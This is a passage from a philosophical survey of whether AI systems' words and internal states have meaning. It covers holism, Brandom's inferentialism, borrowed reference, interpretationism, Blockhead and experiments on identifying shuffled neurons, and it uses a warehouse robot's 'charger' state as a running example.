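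Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity presupposes sameness. Ann's and Bob's concepts of a tiger might be similar because Ann and Bob share most of their beliefs about tigers. But sharing a belief means having beliefs with the same content, which never happens on the holist's view.

Paul Churchland proposed a measure of similarity that avoids this difficulty. He identified concepts with positions in a network's embedding space. Fodor and Lepore objected that one can't compare positions in two spaces unless their axes mean the same thing, and networks with different numbers of units do not even have the same number of axes. Churchland answered in 1998 that the axes don't matter, because one can compare the distances between points within each space. Take two robots whose control networks differ in size:

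| Pair of states | Distance in robot A | Distance in robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Charger and socket | 1 | 2 |
| Charger and shelf | 4 | 8 |
| Socket and shelf | 4 | 8 |

The two sets of points form triangles of the same shape, though no unit in one robot has a counterpart in the other. If the distance between charger and socket in B were 3 instead of 2, the shapes would differ slightly, and Churchland could say the concepts were slightly less similar, since his view doesn't require any content to be exactly the same in both robots.

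*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) defends holism about language models against the same charge of instability. The charge matters here because a little further training can shift many vectors, and a strict holist would have to say that the meanings of all the words involved had changed. On Churchland's measure, the meanings stay almost the same as long as the overall shape the vectors form does.

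This is a good answer to the worry about sharing, but it assumes that someone has already paired the points, as the labels do in the table. An engineer could find the pairs by showing both robots the same objects, but then the pairing would depend partly on the objects, not only on relations among internal states. She could also look for the pairing that best matches the distances, but charger and socket are equally far from shelf, so a pairing that swaps them would fit equally well. Experiments are needed to determine whether real embedding spaces are irregular enough to allow only one good match.

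Even a perfect match would show only that two systems had similar structures. Two identical maps of a warehouse, for example, can both be maps of the wrong building. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss the hypothesis that large AI models are converging on similar internal geometries because they all learn from the same reality, and argue that similar geometry doesn't determine what any of the models represents.

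### C and its neighbours

A single state has no pattern of relations to preserve, so C by itself mirrors nothing. Its conceptual role is also limited, and fits *blue light worth approaching* as well as *charger*.

More connections between C and the robot's other states would help fix C's content. Suppose that C made the robot expect its battery level to rise, and that after a wasted trip the robot still classified the light as blue but stopped treating the thing beneath it as a source of power. C would then play the role of *charger* rather than *blue light*. The robot's inferences would separate the two contents even if every blue light in the warehouse were on a working dock, which is an advantage over theories based only on what activates C.

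Suppose too that the robot linked C to r, its map state for the dock beyond the aisle. Structural theorists who require exploitation would say the two states together represent a charger in that place, because the robot uses them to plan successful trips. An identical map in a robot at the second warehouse would be about the dock there. On Block's view, the two robots' states would have the same conceptual role but refer to different docks.

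On the conceptual role account, understanding a word means having enough of its role, so understanding comes in degrees. The robot has almost none of the role of "charger", because it only outputs the word and draws no conclusions from it.

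## The view that understanding requires giving and answering to reasons

The warehouse robot prints "charger" at docks and draws no conclusions from the word. In 1958 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". His former colleague Robert Brandom, in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), calls this the first lesson that philosophers should have taught cognitive scientists. According to inferentialism, the theory Brandom built on it, the meaning of a claim depends on what would be a reason for it, what it would be a reason for and what it rules out. Someone understands the claim to the extent that she can work out these connections.

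### Labels and descriptions

Brandom imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner finds that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while window shades and dogs are not. She could label things with it and never make a mistake, but she would have no idea what she had found out about them. Or suppose she has to clear an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. At first she knows only that boxes with the same colour of sticker have something in common. Once she learns that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means sort later, a red sticker describes its box, because it follows from the sticker that the box should be thrown away.

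How a system acquired a label and how complicated the label is make no difference. A network that has learned from a million photographs to pick out docks understands its label no more than the wand does if it draws no conclusions from something's being a dock. Harnad had a similar complaint about names that a system cannot combine into statements. Brandom goes further by requiring that the statements have consequences too.

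He borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's idea that a word's use includes both the circumstances in which it is right to apply the word and the consequences of applying it. "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are appropriate in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning won't strike the speaker before he finishes. A theory based only on what prompts people to speak would miss this difference.

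The stickers show that practical consequences count, which seems to help C. When the battery is low, C sends the robot to a dock, much as a red sticker sends a box to the rubbish. But a thermostat's reading also switches on a furnace, and Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* classes thermostats with land mines as devices that merely react. So it can't be enough that one event leads to another. The red sticker differs because it marks what the woman in the attic ought to do with the box, and she can get it wrong.

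### What the parrot lacks

Someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" at red things, and it does so in exactly the circumstances in which a person would say the same. Brandom argues that the person's report draws on two abilities, and that the parrot has only one of them:

- **A reliable response.** The parrot and the person both respond differently to red things and to other things. Even a lump of iron responds differently to different surroundings, since it rusts in some and not in others.
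- **A position in the game of giving and asking for reasons.** The person can tell that a scarlet thing must be red, that a red thing must be coloured and that it can't also be green. She has also committed herself to something, and others may ask her to back it up.

Her grasp of these connections is practical. She must be able to tell good inferences from bad ones, but she needn't be able to state any rules.

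The difference also affects what other people can do with the report. If John says that the traffic light is red, a listener can use what he said as a premise and conclude that the cars should stop. She can also ask him how he knows. She can only infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is probably nearby, because the parrot usually squawks when something red is present. Brandom compares this to relying on a photocell.

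Sellars told a story about a tie shop that shows how a person can be inclined to make a claim without making it. A shopkeeper can tell green ties from blue ones until somebody installs electric lights, under which some blue ties strike him as green. After daylight reveals a few of his mistakes, he learns to say that such a tie "looks green". On Brandom's reading, he still has the urge to call the tie green but withholds his endorsement, and he is not reporting an inner appearance. The parrot could not do this, because it never endorsed anything.

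### How commitments differ from causal links

Conceptual role semantics also ties meaning to inference, but it describes the inferences a system makes or would make, while inferentialism concerns those a speaker ought to make. Suppose a technician says that the charging dock by the door works. She has committed herself to the claim that it supplies power, whether or not she thinks of this. She is entitled to her claim if, say, she charged a robot there this morning. A colleague who saw a forklift cut the cable an hour ago can challenge her, and she must then defend the claim or withdraw it. If she withdraws it, she must also give up whatever she based on it, such as her plan to send two more robots there tonight. If she neither defends nor withdraws it, the commitment remains, and her colleague can hold it against her.

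None of this is true of a wire connecting C to the robot's expectation of power. If the wire fails, the robot just stops expecting power. Teleosemantics does allow for failure, but something can fail in that sense, as a heart can, without having to answer for it with reasons.

Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, describes tracking commitments and entitlements as keeping score. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, because a lucky guess commits her as much as a careful measurement does. Different people may also keep different scores. The colleague attributes to the technician a commitment that she rejects, so she can say of a dead dock that the technician believes it works. The score also depends on context. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines a speaker's obligations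 as whatever she can't deny without incoherence, but allows them to change with the setting. Someone who has moved from Euclid's geometry to hyperbolic geometry may deny what she said before, and so may someone who is now being sarcastic.

The later Wittgenstein argued that the technician cannot simply be following rules stored in her head, because she would then need a further rule for applying each one, and so on without end. Nor can the rule be whatever pattern her behaviour shows, because then everything she did would be correct. Inferentialists conclude that correctness comes from a practice in which people treat one another's words and actions as right or wrong.

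This calls into question the distinction between original and derived meaning, because on this view no speaker's words mean anything independently of interpreters. People can make claims only if they treat one another as making claims. The technician differs from the robot's printout because she also interprets the people who interpret her.

### Davidson's triangle

Social practice might explain why a claim can be wrong, but it is less clear how it makes the claim a claim about docks. Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, offered an answer that he called triangulation. When a child is learning the word "table", tables cause her to say it, but so do patterns of light and events on her retina. Nothing about the child alone determines which of these causes the word refers to. If an adult also responds to tables and notices how the child responds, the causes of their responses can be traced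 back along two lines, which meet at the table and not at either person's retina. Davidson also thought that this triangle of child, adult and table makes error possible. The two usually react alike, so when one reacts differently, the question arises of who is right.

Steels's robots form such a triangle when one names a colour sample and another points to it. The triangle picks out the sample rather than the image in either camera. It is less precise in the warehouse, because the lines from two robots approaching the same dock meet at the dock but also at the blue light on top of it. The robots would need some way to disagree about a lamp on a forklift and to settle the disagreement by checking for power. Davidson did not think the triangle was enough for thought. He thought the two creatures also had to communicate in language, because only then could they have the idea that a belief may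 be false.

That makes his requirement very strong. On this view, someone who grew up alone on an island and learned to build fish traps would have no thoughts about fish. Most people will find that as hard to accept as the claim that Swampman has no thoughts. Triangulation explains more convincingly how creatures that talk to each other come to mean the same thing than how anything first comes to be about the world.

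### Do language models make claims?

A language model seems to have what the parrot lacks, since it readily infers that a scarlet scarf is red and can't be green. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism suits such models better than theories that start from truth or reference. They begin with the kind of inference that Brandom treats as basic. For example, someone with twenty dollars concludes that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. This is invalid in formal logic, since she also needs a shop that sells the book and a way to get there, but people accept it. A model learns thousands of such inferences from text without anyone programming logical rules into it.

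Inferentialists also explain much of what other theories call reference by the way one expression picks up another. Arai and Tsugawa found that when BERT, an early language model, processed the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one of its attention mechanisms linked "it" to "that" and "pig". Arai and Tsugawa also regard human feedback in training as a kind of sanction. A low rating marks an answer as one the model ought not to have produced, so the exchange between raters and model sets a standard of correctness.

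Language models fit Brandom's theory less closely than this suggests. Brandom holds that no language could consist only of observation reports, but also that inferences without any observation would be empty. A model trained only on text is therefore the opposite of the parrot, since it has the inferences but lacks the reliable response to red things. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that such a model fits only an extreme form of inferentialism that leaves out perception, a form Brandom rejects. They add that models that also have sensory input might fit his own version. They also note that his theory is about separate propositions while a network computes with continuous vectors, and they leave open whether the models use concepts.

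Their account of feedback has a more serious problem. They remark that if every text in the training data described apples as rainbow-coloured, the model would too, and that raters could distort its answers just as easily. If correctness is whatever the raters approve, the distorted answers are correct. In Brandom's kind of correction, by contrast, a person who tells a child that the child is wrong can be asked why. Preference tuning turns the raters' verdicts into a number that comes with no reason and that the model can't dispute.

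Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, denies that the models make claims at all. He grants that they offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract statements when someone prompts them to, but he calls the results simulations of assertion. In his view a model conforms to patterns in text without following any rule of inference, much as the parrot conforms to the rule for "red". He considers three other descriptions of what is going on:

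- The model might speak on behalf of someone else, as a press officer does. Sambrotta replies that usually nobody can be identified who stands behind the particular sentence.
- It might be at an early stage of learning to assert, like a small child. He rejects this because he thinks the models are sensitive only to which words go together, and not even partly to what follows from what.
- Its users might be joining in a game of make-believe in which they treat the outputs as claims. He finds this the most helpful, and proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for the outputs.

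His reply about early learning is the weakest. It assumes that a system trained on word sequences can be sensitive only to word sequences, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It is also in tension with his earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs*, in which Sambrotta (2023) argued, following Wittgenstein, that whether someone follows a rule does not depend on what is inside her. If so, the statistics inside a model can't show that it fails to follow a rule.

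That earlier paper emphasized responsibility instead. Sambrotta thought that language users must be able to learn from their mistakes when others blame or reward them, and that we can't hold machines responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. But he said the purpose of blame is to change what people do next, and training also changes what a model does next. The remaining difference is that the machine doesn't suffer. Relying on that difference makes his theory depend on feeling, even though he denied in the same paper that understanding language requires any special subjective experience. He left open the possibility that future systems could become responsible agents.

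A better objection, made in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), is that people assess models' outputs, but the models don't themselves attribute commitments to others or judge whether others are entitled to them. This is a clearer test than Sambrotta's, and the result depends on the system. Arai and Tsugawa mention training in which one model evaluates another's outputs, and an agent that checks a colleague's code and sends it back with objections does at least some of what a scorekeeper does. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks more generally whether systems with no mind or intentions can still take part in linguistic practice.

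The notion of entitlement is useful even to someone with no view on that question. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies it to text that sounds more certain than the evidence allows. If a model writes, without enough evidence, that an effect is large and the matter settled, a reader may use this as a premise and draw conclusions that lack support. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, observes that debates about grounding don't address this problem, because a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements. A model whose states were about Paris could put its population at two million in one answer and five million in the next. With a theory of reference, we can say that at least one answer misrepresents Paris. Poibeau also appeals to commitment and accountability, which explain why something has gone wrong even for a reader who doesn't know the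 city's population.

### What Brandom thinks a machine would need

Brandom's view of machines is more generous than Sambrotta's. He accepts the Turing test, and if a machine could pass it however long and wide-ranging the conversation was, he sees no point in denying that it was really talking. But he doubts whether anyone could program such a machine by combining simpler abilities that don't already involve language. Long division breaks down into multiplication and subtraction, which a pupil can learn without being able to divide. The question is whether talking breaks down in a similar way.

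He admits that he has no knock-down argument that it doesn't, but he thinks the hardest part would be updating, the adjustment of one's other beliefs after learning something new. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. To understand a claim, a speaker must know roughly what difference accepting it would make to her other commitments.
2. The difference depends on everything else she believes, so in principle any belief might matter to any other.
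3. Language lets her define endless odd properties. Jerry Fodor called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so each time the fridge starts up, every floor in the world comes to consist of fridgeons.
4. She must ignore nearly all such changes when she asks whether a floor will bear her weight. But she can't put them on a permanent list of irrelevant facts, because for some question or other each of them would matter.
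5. A creature without language never has to ignore fridgeons, because it can't think of them in the first place.
6. So there is no reason to expect that a program could assemble this skill from abilities that such creatures have.

Human infants do acquire the skill, so Brandom needs another way to explain how. He proposes training, in which a teacher responds to what the learner does and the learner changes how she responds next time. People who can draw horses may learn to draw faces this way even if nobody can break that skill down into steps.

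Language models make this argument look dated. Their developers trained networks instead of analysing talking into simpler abilities, and a current model told about the fridge will not treat the floor as relevant. Yet the trained network runs by multiplying and adding, which a pocket calculator can do without being able to talk. Either training has found a way to break talking down into simpler abilities, which Brandom thought implausible, or the models only seem to update their beliefs. Brandom accepts the Turing test, so he can't easily choose the second option. He could make the testable claim that a long enough conversation would expose the difference, for example if the model failed to stand by what it had said.

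### Animals and infants

Ancient writers credit the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus with a story about a hunting dog that reaches a point where three roads meet. It sniffs at two, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have understood that its prey must have gone that way, though it can't give a reason for anything. Infants pose the same difficulty for this view. A one-year-old who looks for her ball under the sofa appears to understand where it went, long before she can defend a claim about it.

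Inferentialists reply by distinguishing sentience from sapience. The dog is aware of its surroundings and responds to them flexibly, but it doesn't make judgements for which it could owe anyone a reason. Brandom will let others apply the word "concept" to animals and infants, as long as they don't then credit a creature that merely sorts things with everything that follows from describing them. Davidson added that it is often unclear what an animal would believe. If a dog barks up an oak after a cat, and the oak is the oldest tree in the garden, nothing the dog can do seems to show whether it thinks the cat is in that oak or in the oldest tree.

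The reply works for the parrot, which does nothing with its squawk, but Chrysippus's dog acts as though the lack of a scent on two roads were evidence about the third. That is much more than labelling, even if it isn't understanding. The distinction between labels and descriptions therefore leaves out much that lies in between. Teleosemantics has a natural account of these cases, on which the dog's states are about its prey because such states have helped dogs catch prey. Inferentialism is more plausible as an account of what it takes to understand words than of how any state can be about anything.

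Infants learning to talk fit the theory better. When a toddler points at a cow and says "dog", her parents correct her as if she had made a claim, although at first she has hardly done so. Sambrotta regards this treatment as essential to human learning, and Brandom says that understanding a word comes in degrees. The child can therefore become a speaker gradually, by being treated as one before she fully is. But people also correct language models and ask them for reasons, so being treated as a speaker can't be what separates the child from the model. The child must come to take part herself, including by holding her parents to what they have said.

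### What would have to be added to C

C gives the robot the ability it shares with the parrot. The printed word "charger" reliably appears when a dock is present, so it is useful to the staff in the way a photocell is, but the robot has not told them anything.

The robot would have to connect the word "charger" with other words, treating "this is a charger" as a reason to expect power and as ruling out "this is only a lamp". It would also have to use the word without claiming that a charger was there, as in "if that is a charger, the battery will rise". After its trip to the forklift, it would need something like the shopkeeper's caution. C might still switch on at every blue light, but under the loading-bay lamps the robot would report only that something looked like a charger, and wait for the battery reading before saying more.

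The rest involves other speakers. Suppose a second robot uses the first one's report to plan its route, finds a dock with a cut cable and challenges the report. The first robot withdraws the report, cancels its own plans that depended on it and tells a third robot that had also relied on it. The next week, the first robot questions a report from the second, which has been wrong about that dock before. Sambrotta would call all this a simulation if the robots could not be responsible for what they said. It is harder to see what Brandom could say was missing, provided that the robots could do the same for any claim they could make, not only claims about docks.

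## The view that meaning can be inherited or ascribed without contact with the world

Most of the positions so far require the robot to do something, such as recharge at docks or defend its reports, before its word can mean *charger*. Two other ideas require much less. The first is that a speaker can borrow a word's reference from other people without encountering the thing it refers to. The second is that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough, whatever goes on inside it.

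### Borrowed reference

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a speaker's beliefs about a name's bearer don't determine whom the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) adapt one of his examples in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," which is false because Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel.

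Kripke explained such cases by the way a name passes from speaker to speaker. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. Someone far along this chain may have heard of Richard Feynman without being able to tell him from any other physicist. She still refers to Feynman when she uses his name, because the chain of speakers she got it from leads back to him.

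Hilary Putnam added that speakers divide the labour of knowing what words apply to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because she defers to people who can tell the trees apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to the worry that a language model receives only strings of symbols, which don't by themselves determine what they refer to. They reply that the strings have histories. Words that ants happen to trace in the sand have no connection to Peano, but a model trained on the article Luke read would get the word "Peano" from people whose use of it does lead back to Peano. Neither the model nor Luke can detect that history.

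This avoids the obstacle Williams raised, that people often write about coconuts when none are nearby. Borrowing requires only that the word's use goes back to coconuts, not that the word is a sign that one is present. Bender and Koller's octopus might therefore refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a person, so his case shows only that isolation doesn't prevent words from referring. A model might lack something else needed to borrow reference, since it would also have to belong to the community of speakers in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

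### Whether the borrower must intend anything

Kripke thought that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person he heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark. If language models can't intend anything, the chain of borrowing may end when it reaches them.

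How demanding this requirement is depends on which intention the speaker needs. Luke's case shows that a speaker needn't intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that he must intend to use the word as his community does, perhaps without ever thinking about it, as small children presumably do. They leave open whether a language model can have even that intention.

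Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that little remains of Kripke's theory without such intentions, because they link one use of a name to the next. He also argues that history alone can't single out what a word refers to. All the water people have ever talked about contains oxygen, so the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as surely as to H₂O. Deference to chemists doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen, since chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

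C raised the same difficulty, since its history includes blue lights as well as docks. The oxygen argument is a good objection to the claim that history alone determines reference, but it counts less against borrowing. "Water" came to refer to H₂O among people long before anyone trained a language model, and a model might inherit that reference without repeating the process that established it. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

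Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that when a speaker first picks up a name, something must ensure that she will go on using it as others do, but that this need not be an intention. Once she has picked up the name, she needs only to avoid deciding to use it differently, since people mostly utter names without thinking about reference. People initially form an intention to use the name as others do, but Koch argues that a language model's design has the same effect, because developers build models to use words as the writers of the training texts used them.

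Koch's view that this design rules out cases like the aardvark is too strong, because a user can tell a model to call an aardvark "Napoleon" for the rest of a conversation. But without such a request, the model will keep using the name for the emperor, and borrowing seems to require only that.

Others hold that nothing needs to take the place of the intention. Millière and Buckner report that Jessica Pepp defends an "austere" account on which mechanical repetition can pass reference on, and supports it with cases of involuntary reference and with children's use of language. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language itself. She holds that human speech has both, while a model's output has only the second. Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's sentences have the meaning they have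 in English generally, through deference to the linguistic community, although the model lacks what agency and conscious understanding require.

Ambiguous words are a problem for all these accounts. In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they will naturally take her to mean the equipment. But what she said still seems false, so her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant. If a model produced the sentence with no intention, nothing would seem to determine which kind of bat it was about. The history of the word doesn't help, because people have used it for both.

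Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the surrounding text usually settles such questions. A network's internal vectors also differ between "kiwi" the fruit and "kiwi" the bird. This answer is reasonable if those vectors help cause the output, but then the meaning of a sentence depends partly on the model's internal states as well as on the history of the words.

### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the idea that a model passes on meaning as a library does, without beliefs, desires or intentions. They call this view bibliotechnism. If a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rejected the comparison with photocopiers because most of a model's sentences are new. Lederman and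 Mahowald use simpler programs to show how a new sentence could still have derived meaning:

- **Copying words at random.** Each word a program copies from a human text may refer to something. But if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence means nothing, because only luck put them together.
- **Swapping names.** Another program replaces the name in a human sentence with a different one and produces "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has written this before, and it is false, but it is meaningful because the program has kept the structure of the original.
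- **Preserving intelligibility.** A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. A language model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

On this account, the words in a model's new sentence get their meanings from human texts, and the sentence is coherent because the model has learned how people combine words intelligibly. A sentence can be meaningful without being true, so the account also covers statements that models make up.

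The account has trouble explaining how a newly invented name can refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but not because anyone had used it for him before.

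Their stronger case is a model that draws a picture out of text characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a castle and calls one of the towers "Brindle". Nobody could have referred to that tower before, because it didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald consider four human sources from which the new name might get its reference, and find a difficulty with each:

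- **The people who gave feedback during training.** Models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could invent names well enough too.
- **The makers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likewise bases the meaning of a model's output on its designers' intentions. But suppose that one team builds a model to chat and another builds an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
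- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the request for a drawing. The names in the answer would still seem to refer, though no user had intended anything.
- **The reader.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies Kripke's ideas to AI, suggest that a text's meaning depends on what a reader could come to know from it. But imagine a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, which is still not a word.

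These replies rely on intuitions about strange cases, and someone who thinks of models as libraries may not share them. She could deny that the invented names refer to anything, an option Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for. Or she could accept Koch's suggestion that a model might introduce a name by giving a description that its users then adopt. In "the tower on the left is called Brindle", every word except the name has a history of use, and together those words pick out the tower. But on Kripke's theory, introducing a name also requires an intention, so she would need a new account of how naming works.

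### The intentional stance

Lederman and Mahowald think that the new names are easy to explain if models have intentions. This is a smaller claim than it sounds if interpretationism is true. According to this view, which they trace to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett calls explaining and predicting behaviour in this way taking the intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by three criteria:

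- Accuracy: its predictions are mostly right.
- Power: it makes predictions in many different circumstances.
- Tractability: the predictions are easy to work out.

Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when an apple will fall. By contrast, if we know that a friend likes coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, stop after several cups and perhaps want more tomorrow. Atomic physics might predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

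Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model replies that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its weights and training data explain this answer, but in practice we can predict it only by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Ascribing beliefs can help even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably also say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

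On this view, a model can have beliefs without being conscious or very intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, according to many theories, spiders and fish have beliefs. An interpretationist can therefore hold that a model believes something about Lu while leaving open whether it understands French history.

Cappelen and Dever make a much larger claim in their more recent work. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from ordinary descriptions of what it does:

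1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and these descriptions are literally true.
2. Answering questions involves knowing things, and knowing something involves believing it.
3. Making suggestions involves intentions, which in turn involve desires.
4. So ChatGPT has the full set of mental states that such descriptions imply.

The obvious difficulty is the word "answer". A pocket calculator can answer what 17 times 24 is, but few people would conclude that it knows anything. If the calculator's output counts as an answer, answering doesn't require knowledge, and if only things that know can answer, the first step assumes the argument's conclusion. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the descriptions support one another, and that far more of them fit ChatGPT than fit a calculator. That is a better argument, but it comes close to interpretationism because it depends on how well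 the whole set of descriptions explains what ChatGPT does.

### Blockhead

In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, as a counterexample to the Turing test. It has a database of all possible exchanges. When a user types something, the machine finds the matching entry and prints the stored reply. It can hold an intelligent conversation on any subject, but the only intelligence involved seems to be that of the people who wrote the replies.

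Some critics suspect that language models similarly retrieve stored text. Millière and Buckner reply that models do memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much and also produce text that isn't in their training data. If a user had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word messages, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so it must work out most of its replies instead of looking them up. Millière and Buckner add that a more careful sceptic will say that models only fill in the gaps between memorised examples. Comparing the number of possible messages with a model's size can't settle whether that is true.

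Blockhead is still a problem for interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot, had beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than ascribing beliefs to it does. Blockhead makes no such mistakes. Its database would predict every reply perfectly, but nobody could read through it. Ascribing beliefs to Blockhead would accurately predict its replies on any subject with little effort, so it has beliefs by the three criteria.

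An interpretationist could accept this conclusion, though few people will want to. She could also object that nobody could build the machine, but interpretationism is meant to explain what having a belief consists in, so it has to cover imaginary cases too, and its supporters themselves appeal to imaginary aliens whose insides are nothing like ours. Or she could require the behaviour to come from the right kind of internal process, but then behaviour alone would no longer be enough. Blockhead is therefore good evidence that conversation alone can't show whether a system understands anything, and that we also need to know how the system produces its answers.

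### The printed word and the robot's beliefs

If reference can be borrowed, the printed word "charger" refers to chargers whatever C means, because an engineer chose a word that people already used for them. So the printout is wrong when a blue lamp on a forklift triggers it. Kripke's best examples are names of people, but Koch argues that borrowing works for many other kinds of words. "XQ7" has no earlier use to borrow from, so it would refer to docks only if someone had introduced it as a name for them.

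We can infer nothing about the content of C, and little about understanding, from what the printed word refers to. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to beeches, but she at least knows that a beech is a tree. The robot can refer to chargers in print without knowing anything comparable about them.

An interpretationist would look at what the robot does. The description "it drives to blue lights when its battery is low" is as easy to apply as saying that the robot wants power and believes that chargers supply it, and it also predicts the trips to the forklift. Ascribing a belief about chargers therefore adds nothing. But if the robot learned to ignore the forklift, found docks by their hum when the lights failed and stayed away from a dock after a report of a cut cable, one belief about chargers would predict all this more simply than a list of separate habits. Even then,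 the interpretationist would not have to identify the belief with C, because she ascribes it to the robot as a whole and does not require any single internal state to correspond to it.

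## Can relations alone match internal states to things?

Someone has to pair up the points of two networks before comparing them Churchland's way, unless the distances between points are irregular enough that only one pairing fits well. Real networks have far more states than the three in the charger, socket and shelf example, and researchers have tested whether the relations among those states are enough to identify each one.

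### Identifying shuffled neurons

The simplest test uses small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, starts from the fact that one program can open a string of bits as a picture while another plays it as a sound. He measures such ambiguity as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains for someone who knows the representation R. For a particular representation r, the uncertainty is

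−Σ p(i | r) log₂ p(i | r)

where the sum runs over the possible interpretations i. H(I|R) is the average of this quantity over all representations. A neuron that could equally well stand for any of ten digits has an ambiguity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it could stand for only one digit, its ambiguity is zero.

Each of Lässig's networks has ten output neurons, one for each digit. He shuffled them so that their order no longer revealed which was which, and then tried to recover the digits:

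1. He calculated how similar the incoming weights of each pair of output neurons were, which gave a ten-by-ten table of similarities.
2. He averaged the tables of five other networks whose labels he knew, to make a reference table.
3. For each test network, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten neurons and kept the one whose table came closest to the reference.

Lässig identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units during training. With standard training he identified 38 percent, and guessing would have given 10 percent. Both kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well, so a network's performance is not a guide to how easy its neurons are to identify. Lässig suggests that dropout makes the neurons for similar digits rely on the same features, which gives each digit a more distinctive place in the pattern.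 In the standard networks, many wrong orderings fitted the reference almost as well as the right one.

When Lässig used only two output neurons, the method did no better than guessing. Two neurons have just one similarity between them, and it stays the same when they swap places. A third neuron can distinguish them if it is more similar to one than to the other. As he added neurons, the method's advantage over guessing grew steadily. A neuron's similarities to the other nine were much less informative without the similarities among those nine, presumably because nine numbers help little if nobody knows which neuron each number refers to.

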